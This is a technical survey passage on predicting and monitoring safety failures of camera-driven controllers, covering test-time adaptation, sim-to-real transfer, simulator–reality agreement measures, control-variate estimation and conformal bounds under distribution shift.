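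Reinforcement learning researchers have reached similar conclusions about ranking controllers. *MDP Playground* (2019) presents a set of configurable toy tasks and warns that, although such tasks yield broad insights that transfer, they are probably worse than complex tasks at distinguishing similar methods. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also questions the usefulness of ranking algorithms by their performance in small simulations.

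### The case for simple tasks

The usual defence of simple tasks is that they work as a first screen. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of safety problems on a grid like a chessboard, describes its tasks as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated setting. Passing these checks is weak evidence of safety, since an algorithm can behave safely in a simple task and still be unsafe in a more complicated one.

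The argument seems sound for safety predictors. If a predictor can't foresee a slow drift off an empty track, its designers can discover that weakness without damaging a car. But a failure may also come from poor tuning or a mismatch with the task. A network pre-trained on photographs might do badly on the crude drawings in the racing task and still work well on a real road. Testers should rule out such explanations before rejecting a design.

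Simple tasks also let researchers isolate causes. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares its small tasks to programmers' unit tests for single functions, because each task targets one ability and removes other influences. In the hot-plate task, the two filters had the same vehicle, plate and learning algorithm and differed only in their images, so the missing heat information must explain why the vehicle stayed on the plate with one of them. Investigators of a crash in city traffic would struggle to separate such a cause from many others.

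Simple tasks also take little compute, so researchers can repeat training runs many times, which the published predictor comparisons do not do. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) re-examined a set of improvements to deep Q-networks on small tasks and broadly reproduced findings from a much larger benchmark. Results from 10 training runs per method were inconclusive, so the researchers ran 100, which cuts the margin of error to about a third. They note that 100 runs would be impractical in most large environments.

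A tester can also add the missing difficulties back one at a time. For example, a second car on the racing track would introduce another road user, and a cart-pole motor that weakens as it heats up would introduce a hidden hazard. The simulator would still provide the second car's intended path and the motor's temperature, so the tester could tell which difficulty caused a drop in the score.

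## Carrying a predictor to new images and physical machines

A predictor trained on a simulated car can fail on a physical one even if both cars drive the same way. Real light, shadows and camera noise change the pictures, so the predictor may misread a position it would judge correctly in the simulator. It can also fail when the pictures are clear but the situation is new, for example when the physical car slides on a dusty floor and no simulated car ever slid. Within a single task, Mao and colleagues similarly distinguish between distorted images of familiar driving, which their composite predictors produce, and a car following a path unlike any in the training data.

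Distorting an image doesn't change whether the scene it shows is safe. A car on the grass is unsafe however blurred the picture is, so the predictor only has to read the picture correctly. An unfamiliar situation, however, can change what happens next. If the physical car has less grip than the simulated one, the same view of a bend may be followed by a crash instead of a clean exit. A better evaluator of forecast images doesn't help with this, because the forecast itself is wrong.

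### Adapting the evaluator to each image

For distorted pictures, Mao and colleagues use marginal entropy minimization with one test point (MEMO), a method Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) introduced for classifying photographs. MEMO adjusts the evaluator's weights θ for each new image y without labels.

1. Make B altered copies of the image, a₁(y), …, a_B(y), for example by changing the contrast or rotating it.
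2. Run the evaluator V on every copy and average its probabilities for each class s, which is "safe" or "unsafe": p̄(s) = (1/B) Σᵢ V_θ(s | aᵢ(y)).
3. Calculate the entropy of this average, H = −Σₛ p̄(s) ln p̄(s). It is 0 if the average is certain and 0.69 if it is evenly split.
4. Take one gradient step that lowers the entropy, θ⁺ = θ − η∇H, where η is the step size.
5. Judge the original image with the new weights θ⁺.

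All the copies show the same scene, so they should get the same answer. MEMO therefore uses the entropy of the average prediction instead of the average of the entropies, so that it can detect disagreement between copies. If the evaluator gives one copy a 0.99 chance of being safe and another 0.01, both predictions are confident, and the average entropy is only 0.06. But the average probability is 0.5, which has the maximum entropy.

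Suppose a distorted forecast shows a car off the road, and the evaluator gives it a 0.6 chance of being safe. Four altered copies get 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their average is 0.3, with an entropy of 0.61. To keep the arithmetic short, let the evaluator have a single adjustable weight b, which starts at 0 and is added to the log-odds of "safe" for every image. Writing p̄ for the average chance of "safe" and pᵢ for the chance given to copy i, the gradient is

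dH/db = ln((1 − p̄)/p̄) × (1/B) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 0.847 × 0.19 = 0.161.

With a step size of 4, b becomes −0.64. The entropy of the average falls to 0.49, and the original image's predicted chance of being safe falls from 0.60 to 0.44, so the answer changes from "safe" to "unsafe". A real evaluator has many thousands of weights, and the step changes all of them.

With only two classes, lowering the entropy always pushes the average prediction further towards the class that is already more probable. In the example, averaging the four copies would also have given "unsafe", without changing any weights. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on artistic renditions of objects, where a standard network had an error rate of 63.9 per cent. Plain averaging reduced it to 61.3 per cent and MEMO to 58.8, but MEMO also adjusted the network's normalisation layers, which by itself reduced the error rate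 to 61.1. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, plain averaging did slightly better than MEMO. Mao and colleagues list no scores for plain averaging, so their results don't show whether changing the weights works better than averaging alone.

The alterations must not change the correct answer. Mao and colleagues use seven: two contrast adjustments, rotation, shear, shifting the image, reducing the number of brightness levels, and solarization, which inverts the bright pixels. Solarization seems well chosen, since some distorted forecasts have inverted colours. Rotation and shear are riskier for the cart pole because its limit is only 6 degrees. Rotating the picture by 10 degrees makes an upright pole lean. The rail tilts with it, but an evaluator that relies only on the pole would report a violation. Shear, unlike rotation, also changes the angle between the pole and the rail.

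### Results on shifted forecasts

Mao and colleagues tested the evaluators on ordinary images and on the two hand-labelled sets of 500 forecasts, one heavily distorted and one mixed. The table gives F1 score / false positive rate (FPR) in per cent. The latent evaluator works directly on the compressed forecast and does not use MEMO.

| Task | Evaluator | Ordinary | Distorted | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
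| Racing car | Image | 99.6 / 0.4 | 63.9 / 52.8 | 78.2 / 23.5 |
| | Latent | 98.8 / 2.2 | 65.7 / 30.8 | 80.3 / 19.6 |
| | Image with MEMO | 97.1 / 0.6 | 81.7 / 7.1 | 91.3 / 4.4 |
| Cart pole | Image | 99.7 / 0.5 | 67.2 / 21.5 | 91.1 / 9.9 |
| | Latent | 99.7 / 0.6 | 69.1 / 18.3 | 89.3 / 7.7 |
| | Image with MEMO | 99.1 / 1.3 | 76.5 / 16.7 | 96.6 / 10.0 |
| Donkey Car | Image | 96.2 / 2.7 | 93.0 / 18.3 | 94.4 / 6.1 |
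| | Latent | 97.2 / 3.1 | 92.2 / 12.0 | 94.7 / 5.3 |
| | Image with MEMO | 96.1 / 3.2 | 94.1 / 9.2 | 96.0 / 5.4 |

Adaptation greatly reduces the evaluator's errors on the racing car. If half of the 500 distorted forecasts show an unsafe car, the plain evaluator wrongly labels about 132 of those 250 as safe, and the adapted one about 18. On the Donkey Car, MEMO halves the false positive rate on distorted forecasts but raises F1 by only 1.1 points, because the plain evaluator already did well there.

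MEMO's results are weakest on the cart pole. On the mixed set, it raises F1 from 91.1 to 96.6, but the FPR stays at about 10 per cent, so the improvement comes from recognising more safe cases. On the distorted set, the FPR falls by about 5 points, which could be chance if the set has about 250 unsafe forecasts. The rotated and sheared copies may partly explain the weak results, but confirming this would require a test without them.

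Mao and colleagues' claim that the adapted evaluators consistently outperform the other two on the shifted sets holds for F1 but not always for FPR. On the mixed sets for the cart pole and the Donkey Car, the latent evaluator has the lowest FPR, and it needs no adaptation. MEMO also slightly worsens performance on ordinary images. It raises the FPR for the cart pole from 0.5 to 1.3 per cent, so it may be better to adapt only when an image looks distorted.

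The table doesn't show how much MEMO improves the prediction of the actual outcome, because the labels describe the forecast and not what the real car did. None of the evaluators moved between a simulator and a physical car either. The Donkey Car's evaluator was trained on real Donkey Car images, and the distortion came from its own forecasts.

Speed may also be a problem. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds per photograph with 64 copies and 0.10 seconds with four, while the racing simulation produces a new image every 0.02 seconds. The safety evaluator should run faster because it is a much smaller network and its images have fewer pixels, but a tester would have to account for the delay when measuring the warning time.

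### Confident errors and an outdated bound

Low entropy means that the evaluator is confident, but it can still be wrong. If the four copies in the example had averaged 0.7 instead of 0.3, the same procedure would have made the evaluator more confident that a car on the grass was safe. The large drop in FPR shows that this was uncommon on the racing-car forecasts.

MEMO is less suited to unfamiliar situations because it cannot detect when the evaluator is wrong about every copy. If a clear picture shows a skid that the evaluator has never encountered, and it gives every copy a 0.99 chance of being safe, the entropy is already close to 0. The gradient in the one-weight example would be about a quarter as large as before, and it would point towards "safe".

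Errors can also build up if the weights carry over from one image to the next. When Zhang and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, the network tended to end up giving every image the same label with full confidence. A safety evaluator on a car that is safe most of the time would probably drift towards labelling every image "safe". The formula from Mao and colleagues adapts the weights to a single image, and an implementation should restore the original weights after each one.

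MEMO also conflicts with the conformal bound on the predicted safety chance, because the bound applies to one fixed predictor and MEMO changes the weights. The errors measured on the validation data come from the predictor before adaptation. Adaptation is designed to push probabilities towards 0 or 1, so an output of 0.9 afterwards may not indicate the same chance of safety as it did before.

If the weights return to their original values after each image, the copies, the gradient step and the final answer form one fixed procedure. A tester can recalibrate that procedure and compute a new bound for it. Running it on the 60,000 validation images for the racing car would take about 1.7 hours, at 0.10 seconds per image. If the weights carry over, each answer depends on earlier images, and this recalibration no longer works. In either case, a bound for a physical car requires labelled images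 from that car.

### Preparing a model in simulation

Other methods prepare a network for real camera images before it is deployed. *Domain randomization* varies the simulated colours, textures, lighting and camera position so widely that a real photograph may look like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. On real images it was accurate to about 1.5 centimetres. The network transferred from simulation to reality, but it estimated positions, not safety.

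An error of 1.5 centimetres would be good enough for judging whether a small car is currently in its lane. Predicting the next few seconds also requires modelling the car's motion correctly, so the simulator would have to vary grip, motor strength and steering delay. The predicted chance of staying safe would then be an average over many possible cars, unless the recent images reveal which car it is. If half of the simulated cars get round a bend, the predicted chance is 0.5, even though the physical car may always make it.

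*Image translation* changes the images instead of the predictor. A network makes real images look simulated, and a model trained in simulation takes them as input. *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (James, Wohlhart and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to turn randomised simulated images into a plain version of the same scene. The network then translated real camera images for a grasping controller trained in simulation. Without any real training data, the robot picked up unfamiliar objects in 70 per cent of attempts, almost twice the rate with randomisation alone.

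The translator may change the detail that a safety predictor relies on. For example, if it learned mostly from images of cars in the middle of their lane, it might draw a car near the lane boundary slightly too far inside. A grasping robot can try again after such an error, but a safety predictor can't detect the error from the altered image. Testers should therefore compare the safety labels of images before and after translation, focusing on cases near the safety limit.

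*Fine-tuning* trains a simulation-trained model further on a small amount of real data. James and colleagues did this with 5,000 real grasps and raised the success rate to 91 per cent, comparable to a system trained on 580,000 real grasps. This model was also a controller that had moved from simulation to a robot.

A safety predictor might need just as little real data, but nobody has shown this for the tasks discussed here. At the pace of the Donkey Car's labellers, 1,000 labels would take about half an hour to an hour. The number of separate failures in the labelled images would probably matter more than the number of images.

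### Pretrained models with readable states

A predictor could also start from large models trained on general data. *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) combines two such models without further training. The Segment Anything Model outlines the objects in each picture, and a program calculates the centre of each outline and drops the objects that never move. A large language model (GPT-3.5 or Gemma 7B) then receives the positions and the controller's actions as text and predicts the next positions. To forecast further ahead, the program moves the objects' pixels to the predicted positions and passes the new picture to the controller, which supplies the next action.

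This system's states are ordinary positions, so it doesn't need an evaluator trained on labelled images. Instead, a formula checks whether the cart pole leans less than 45 degrees or whether a simulated lunar lander stays above its landing zone. The prediction counts as safe only if the condition holds at every step up to the horizon. Changing the camera would require no retraining as long as the segmentation model still found the right objects.

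The table shows F1 / FPR in per cent, with eight input steps and the longest horizon for each task. The cart-pole column covers runs in which the pole was falling.

| Forecaster | Lunar lander, k = 60 | Cart pole, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.4 / 0.0 | 85.4 / 89.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 70.1 / 26.4 | 90.6 / 100 |
| Small network trained on object positions | 0.0 / 0.0 | 97.4 / 16.7 |
| Standard world model | 78.0 / 100 | 85.8 / 99.8 |

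GPT-3.5 never labelled an unsafe landing as safe at this horizon, but it recognised only 43 per cent of the safe ones. On the cart pole, it missed nine out of ten unsafe cases and Gemma missed all of them, because both models forecast the pole's angle poorly. At 30 steps, GPT-3.5's predictions for a falling pole were off by 36 degrees on average, and Gemma's by 30 degrees. These errors are large even for a 45-degree limit, and would make a test against the 6-degree limit used in the other cart-pole tests meaningless. The small network, trained on 30,000 sequences, did far better on this task.

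The lunar-lander comparison is of limited use because neither alternative to GPT-3.5 was competent. The standard world model classified every unsafe case as safe, and the small network failed to identify any safe case. The language models are also old, and newer ones might forecast better. Both tasks were simulated, so the study didn't test a move to a physical machine. The readable state may be the study's more lasting contribution, since a tester can check a predicted angle directly and find out which part of the system failed.

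### Training again on the physical machine

In the published cases closest to a safety predictor, researchers reused the design but trained new networks on real data. For the Donkey Car, Mao and colleagues trained the predictors on hand-labelled images from the car itself. They mention transfer from simulation only as a future way to reduce labelling. The Donkey Car scores therefore show that the designs can learn from real camera images, but not that a predictor trained on the simulated racing car would work on the Donkey Car.

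In *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing*, Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2023) avoided labelling by hand. They used two networks. The controller turns camera images into steering and speed, and the state predictor estimates the car's sideways position, its heading relative to the track and the track's curvature. Wheel and motion sensors supply the speeds. A barrier function then uses this state to correct the controller near the edge of the lane.

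With h as the distance to the lane boundary, the simplest such rule is

dh/dt ≥ −λh.

The closer the car is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. With λ = 2.5 per second, the value in the CARLA tests, a car 40 centimetres from the boundary may approach it at up to 1 metre per second, but at 10 centimetres the limit is 0.25. Steering affects the sideways position only through several intermediate quantities, so Kalaria and colleagues use a version with three derivatives,

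h‴ + 3λh″ + 3λ²h′ + λ³h ≥ 0.

At each step, an optimiser searches for a command that satisfies the rule for both boundaries and is as close as possible to the controller's own. Because the state is only an estimate, the program runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures uncertainty by the spread of the estimates. The rule must then hold with a set probability, but the optimiser can still break it by accepting a penalty, which strongly discourages violations without ruling them out. The spread may also be small when all the estimates are wrong.

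Training started with one lap by an expert controller with full sensors. In later rounds the networks drove, and the expert supplied the correct commands for further training. The table shows the first round in which the learned controller completed the track. (For the racing line in CARLA, the paper's text gives slightly different numbers from its lap times, which the table follows.)

| Vehicle and target path | Without barrier | With barrier |
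|---|---|---|
| CARLA, centre line | 7 | 3 |
| CARLA, racing line | 10 | 6 |
| 1/10-scale car, centre line | 6 | 4 |
| 1/10-scale car, racing line | 9 | 4 |

The barrier helped in all four comparisons, including the two on a physical car in a lane about 80 centimetres wide. Each comparison appears to rest on a single training sequence, so the exact number of rounds saved is uncertain. The physical car used new networks, trained on images of its own track and on true positions from a laser scanner and a map. A similar sensor could have labelled the Donkey Car's images too, but someone would have had to install it and map the track.

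*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, October 2026) describes a failure monitor for robot arms that needs only one label per run, "success" or "failure", so people don't have to judge individual images. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful run and rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a failed one. The even rise is a crude assumption, because a frame halfway through a failed run gets a risk of 0.5 even if the robot makes its mistake much later.

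ReAP has a detector and a predictor. A large pretrained image network with fixed weights turns the camera images into features, which the detector learns to compress into a short state and use to estimate the current risk. The predictor takes that state and the actions the controller is about to carry out, usually ten steps, and forecasts the later state. The same risk estimator is applied to both states, and either estimate can set off an alarm. Using the planned actions reduces uncertainty about what the controller will do. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed and on successful runs, fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

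Across four simulated combinations of controller and task set, the full monitor had an average balanced accuracy of 0.80. On a physical two-armed robot, it scored 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. Liu and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each physical task, on 200, 42 and 40 real runs respectively, and used further real runs to choose settings and alarm thresholds. The similar averages in simulation and on the robot therefore don't show that a monitor trained in simulation works on a physical machine. Each physical test had 40 runs, probably with 10 to 20 failures, so one more missed failure would lower a score by 0.025 to 0.05. The alarms did not change the robot's actions, so the tests measured the accuracy of the warnings and not whether they could prevent failures.

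ReAP was transferred within simulation without retraining, but it lost accuracy. The table compares the transferred monitors with monitors trained for the same controller and tasks.

| Change | Balanced accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From the OpenVLA controller to π₀ | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| From the π₀ controller to OpenVLA | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| From seven tasks to three unseen ones (OpenVLA) | 0.77 | 0.68 |

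Random guessing scores 0.5, so the last two monitors lost about a third of their advantage over guessing. Liu and colleagues measured the drop on unseen tasks after setting new thresholds on runs of those tasks. A second score, which also rewards early alarms, fell to 0.57 on the unseen tasks, compared with 0.5 for a monitor that never raises an alarm. The simulator, robot and camera stayed the same throughout. Moving to a physical machine would change these too, so a tester should expect to collect at least some labelled runs on it.

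## Carrying test results and guarantees to real systems

A tester might combine thousands of simulated runs with a few dozen physical ones, but how much the simulated runs add depends on how closely the simulation matches the physical system. Researchers have measured this match mostly for controllers. Their results still matter for safety predictors, which have to predict what the controller and the machine will do.

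### The same tests on a simulated and a physical car

For *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues ran the same 321 one-lap tests on a Donkey Car and on a simulated copy of the car and its track. They used three published designs for networks that steer from camera images (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch). They trained each design twice, once on 30 laps of human driving in the simulator and once on 30 laps on the physical track. The two cars had the same architectures but different weights, so some disagreements between their results may come from the training rather than the environment.

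On clean images, the distributions of steering commands in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths differed. The physical car turned more sharply and corrected its steering more often. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and the delay before the wheels respond caused the difference. A test that compared only the networks' commands would not have detected it.

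Of the tests, 285 used camera images corrupted in 19 ways at five strengths. The table counts severe failures, in which the car left the road and could not get back.

| Corruption | Tests in each environment | Severe failures, simulator | Severe failures, physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
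| Lower image quality | 45 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 285 | 152 | 191 |

The car's failures were more often severe in the physical tests than in the simulated ones, although the overall failure rates, including milder failures, were similar at 72 and 69 per cent. Of the 39 additional severe failures in the physical tests, 36 involved blur or changes in brightness, contrast or saturation. The physical camera's own blur and the changing light in the room may have added to the artificial corruption.

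Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual tests. Stocco and colleagues scored each test from 0 to 15, with higher scores for failures that were severe or happened early in the lap. Only 58 per cent of the corruption tests had the same score in the physical and simulated environments. The physical result was worse in 27 per cent of the tests, and the simulated result was worse in 15 per cent.

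The other 36 tests were adversarial attacks that added a fixed pattern to the camera images, calculated from the training images to push the steering to one side. They caused 28 severe failures in the simulator and 22 on the physical car, and no test went worse on the physical car than in the simulator. The simulator understated the danger from blur and overstated the danger from these attacks, so no single correction factor would make its results match those from the physical car.

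### Choosing which tests to repeat on the physical car

The most worrying tests are those that a car passes in simulation and fails in reality. Of 86 tests that the car passed in the simulator, it failed 25 in reality, 21 of them severely. Stocco and colleagues looked for a measurement in simulation that would identify such tests in advance. The network's uncertainty was more useful than the car's sideways position, which did not help. They estimated uncertainty as Kalaria and colleagues did, from the spread of the network's outputs over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off.

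A tester who repeated only the tests with above-median uncertainty would run 42 physical tests instead of 86 and find 21 of the 25 failures. A random choice of 42 tests would reveal about 12. All four failures that the rule missed were severe, so it missed 19 per cent of the severe failures. The paper reports 5 per cent because it divides the four by all 86 tests. DAVE-2 accounts for 16 of the 25 failures, so there is little evidence that the rule works as well for other networks.

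The uncertainty values themselves were higher on the physical car than in the simulator, by a negligible amount for DAVE-2 but a large amount for Epoch. A monitor whose alarm threshold was set in the simulator could therefore raise far too many alarms on the physical machine, even if it ranks the tests correctly.

### Finding the part of the simulation that is wrong

A simulator can get the images wrong, the motion wrong, or both. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) adds two set-ups between full simulation and real-world testing to separate these errors. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a physical car drives around a room while its controller receives simulated images. Motion-capture cameras track the car 100 times a second, and the simulator draws the scene from the matching position. In *mixed-reality*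 testing, the controller receives real camera images with simulated obstacles drawn into them.

Hundreds of tests used a car based on the Donkey Car, in two rooms and with two kinds of controller. One controller was a single network that mapped images to commands, and the other had separate modules for detecting obstacles, planning and steering. Errors in the simulated sensor data contributed more to the differences in behaviour than errors in the simulated motion. Mixed reality reproduced the physical failures better than full simulation or vehicle-in-the-loop testing did. The tests used small indoor tracks with stationary obstacles, so motion errors could matter more for a heavy vehicle on a wet road, where motion is harder to simulate.

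Mixed reality would be well suited to testing safety predictors. A car can hit a virtual obstacle without damage, and the tracking system supplies the car's position, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

Both Donkey Car studies used a *digital twin*, which Wang and colleagues describe as a digital representation of a particular physical machine or process that is kept synchronised with it. A twin can also include people. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) uses a full-scale twin and virtual reality to compare how people behave towards an automated vehicle in real and virtual settings. A predictor tested with simulated pedestrians would need this kind of check, because even in a simulator with perfect images and physics, pedestrians can step out when real ones would not.

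### Measuring agreement

Suppose a tester scores four predictors by the share of unsafe cases they catch, on a physical car and in two simulators.

| Predictor | Physical car | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Each simulator puts one pair of predictors in the wrong order, so Spearman's rank correlation is 0.80 for both. But Simulator 1 reverses A and B, which are almost equally good, while Simulator 2 ranks D above C, although D catches far fewer unsafe cases.

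Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) to distinguish such cases. With R for physical scores, the violation for a pair is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator orders the pair wrongly and 0 if it orders the pair correctly. The measure takes the worst violation for each of the N methods and averages them:

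MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j).

For Simulator 1, A and B each have a worst violation of 0.02 and the others have none, so the MMRV is 0.04/4 = 0.01. For Simulator 2, it is 0.40/4 = 0.10. The more familiar Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, is 0.99 for Simulator 1 and 0.60 for Simulator 2. It also distinguishes the simulators here, but small random differences can lower it sharply when all the methods have similar physical scores.

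Li and colleagues used both measures to check SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for robot-arm controllers trained on real data. They matched the simulated arm's movements to recordings of the physical arm and placed photographs of the real surroundings behind the simulated objects. Across six controllers and three tasks, the MMRV averaged 0.056 and the Pearson correlation 0.924. Ranking the controllers by their prediction error on recorded data did much worse, with an average MMRV of 0.375 and an average correlation of 0.308.

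Making only part of the scene more realistic did not reliably help. In a drawer-opening test with three controllers, the MMRV was 0.087 in the unmodified simulation. It worsened to 0.142 when Li and colleagues matched the background and drawer to the real scene but not the robot's appearance, and improved to 0.050 when they matched all three. They suspect that controllers perform worse when parts of the scene don't match each other visually.

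*AutoEval* (2025) compared SIMPLER with an automated system for testing physical robots and found that SIMPLER's scores agreed less well with physical tests run by people. The measures used to evaluate SIMPLER are still in use. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports Pearson correlation and MMRV, and *H2RBench* (2026) adds Spearman's correlation.

How bad a given MMRV is depends on the spread of the physical scores. The eight predictors that Mao and colleagues tested on the physical Donkey Car had F1 scores between 69.9 and 77.2 per cent at the longest horizon. The simulated racing car's MMRV against those scores is about 0.05. This is similar to SIMPLER's average, but it is close to the worst possible value here, because a complete reversal of the ranking would give only 0.06. The racing car's rank correlation of −0.19 is consistent with this. The cart pole's MMRV is about 0.02.

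None of these measures shows whether the scores themselves are accurate. Simulator 1 has a very high correlation and a very low MMRV, yet it overstates every predictor's score by 5 to 12 percentage points. This error doesn't affect the choice between A and D, but it matters a great deal to someone who must show that a predictor misses fewer than 20 per cent of unsafe cases. B meets that limit in the simulator, where it misses 10 per cent, but not on the car, where it misses 22 per cent.

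### Combining many simulated runs with a few physical ones

To estimate the level itself, a tester needs physical runs, but simulated ones can make each of them more informative. The method of *control variates* does this by running the same situations in both environments. Let Fᵢ be the physical result in situation i and Gᵢ the simulated result in the same situation, for n situations in all. Let G′ⱼ be the results of k further simulated runs. The estimate of the average physical result is

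μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σⱼ βG′ⱼ.

The simulator's own bias cancels, because βG is subtracted in one term and added back in the other. All the runs must come from the conditions the tester cares about. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the best weight as β = [k/(k + n)] Cov(G, F)/Var(G), which leads to a variance of

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) [1 − (k/(k + n)) ρ²] Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. With ρ = 0.8 and so many simulated runs that k/(k + n) is almost 1, the variance falls to 1 − 0.64 = 36 per cent of its value without simulation. Each physical run then counts for 1/0.36, or about 2.8 runs.

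Suppose a predictor judges 125 situations on a physical car and gets 25 wrong, an error rate of 20 per cent. In simulated versions of the same situations it also gets 25 wrong, and 21 of the errors occur in both. The covariance is 21/125 − 0.2² = 0.128 and each variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so ρ and β are both 0.8. In many thousands of further simulated situations, the error rate is 24 per cent. The 125 situations were evidently a little easier than average, so the estimate for the physical car rises to

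0.20 + 0.8 × (0.24 − 0.20) = 0.232.

The standard error falls from 3.6 to 2.1 percentage points, as it would with about 347 physical runs and no simulated ones. With only 125 further simulated runs, the variance would fall to 68 per cent of its original value instead of 36 per cent, and each physical run would count for about 1.5 physical runs without simulation.

The gain depends heavily on the correlation. A physical run counts for at most 1.3 runs at ρ = 0.5 and about 10 at ρ = 0.95. SIMPLER reports a different correlation, which compares the average scores of different controllers. Control variates need the physical and simulated results of one system to agree situation by situation, so a simulator can rank controllers well and still be poor at predicting which runs will fail.

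### What the method saved in practice

Luo and colleagues used the method to estimate the average distance to the nearest other vehicle, with data from 138 real intersection events and 781 additional simulated ones. Adding the simulations reduced the estimate's variance by 83 per cent, and they calculate that matching this precision without simulation would have required 807 real events. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, no doubt helped by a simulator that reconstructs each scene from the recorded drive. A predictor's right-or-wrong answers would probably correlate less well than distances do, because a small difference near the safety limit can change whether the answer is right.

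The same paper reports a much weaker result for a four-legged robot. The correlation between simulated and physical errors in following a speed command was 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3 per cent. Luo and colleagues then trained a network to predict the physical error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but the training used 40 or 50 of the 200 paired runs, so the variance fell by only about 6 per cent overall.

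In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tested robot arms that pick up and place objects, with 60 paired trials at a time.

| Controller and starting positions | Correlation | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, the same positions without the hardest | about −0.05 | none |

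The π₀ rows show that the correlation can depend on a single starting position. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was harder than the others, but without it, the simulator's results gave almost no information about which trials would succeed.

By the variance formula, a correlation of 0.72 would save nearly half of the trials. This method saves less, partly because it subtracts the simulated result at full weight instead of choosing the best β, and partly because its confidence intervals are valid even for small samples. Intervals from ordinary control variates may be invalid there, because they rely on a variance estimated from a few paired runs. In tests that used one simulator as a stand-in for reality, Badithela and colleagues found that the control-variate intervals could contain the true value less often as the number of simulated runs grew. A tester who wants a guarantee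 should therefore accept the smaller saving.

Exact pairs are often hard to get, because someone would have to measure the position of every object in the physical test and reproduce it in simulation. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, replace the simulated twin with a network that predicts the result from a description of the situation, such as features of the first camera image. The network can learn from data from simulations, older controllers or other countries. Physical results that it did not train on are then used to correct its bias. When they used American driving data to help evaluate a driving network in Germany, the variance of the estimate fell by 15 to 20 per cent, so each German test counted for about 1.2 ordinary tests. Their largest reduction, 38.4 per cent, came from an experiment that used closed-loop simulation in place of physical tests.

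These methods are least useful for the rare errors that matter most. If a predictor misses none of 300 unsafe cases on the physical car, F is 0 in every case, so its measured covariance with G is 0. The estimated β is then 0, and the simulated runs drop out of the formula. The simulated runs can still help a tester find situations worth trying on the physical car.

### Keeping a conformal guarantee after a shift

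Moving from a simulator to a physical car breaks the exchangeability that ordinary conformal prediction relies on. Two extensions allow for some shift between the old and new conditions. One requires knowing how the conditions differ, and the other requires only a limit on how much they differ.

Tibshirani, Foygel Barber, Candès and Ramdas described the reweighting approach in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration case x gets the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which is how common such a case is in the new conditions divided by how common it was in the old ones. The bound is the smallest c for which

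Σ w(xᵢ) over cases with error at most c ≥ (1 − α) [Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x_new)],

where the sum on the right covers all calibration cases. If no c satisfies this, the bound is infinite.

For example, suppose a predictor forecasts a car's sideways position, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 4 centimetres on straights and between 0 and 10 centimetres in bends. In the simulator, 10 per cent of the cases are bends, and the 95 per cent bound is 5 centimetres, because half of the errors in bends and none on straights exceed it. On the physical track, half of the cases are bends, so the same bound covers only 75 per cent of the errors. Reweighting gives each bend a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each straight a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. This raises the bound to 9 centimetres and restores the 95 per cent coverage. The uneven weights also make the bound noisier, so 1,000 calibration cases give about the same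 precision as 360 equally weighted ones.

Weighting the results for straights and bends gives a correct bound only if bends are as difficult on the physical track as in the simulator. If the floor is slippery and the errors in bends reach 15 centimetres, the bound will be wrong even if the weights are correct.

With whole images, the weights are the main obstacle. The usual way to estimate them is to train a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones and convert its probabilities into ratios. But simulated and real images are easy to tell apart. Suppose the classifier, trained on equal numbers of both, gives each of 1,000 simulated images a 0.001 chance of being real and a new camera image a 0.999 chance. The simulated images then have a total weight of about 1 and the new image has a weight of 999, so the bound is infinite. The tester could calculate weights from a few quantities,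 such as speed and the sharpness of the bend, but this assumes that nothing else about the images affects the errors.

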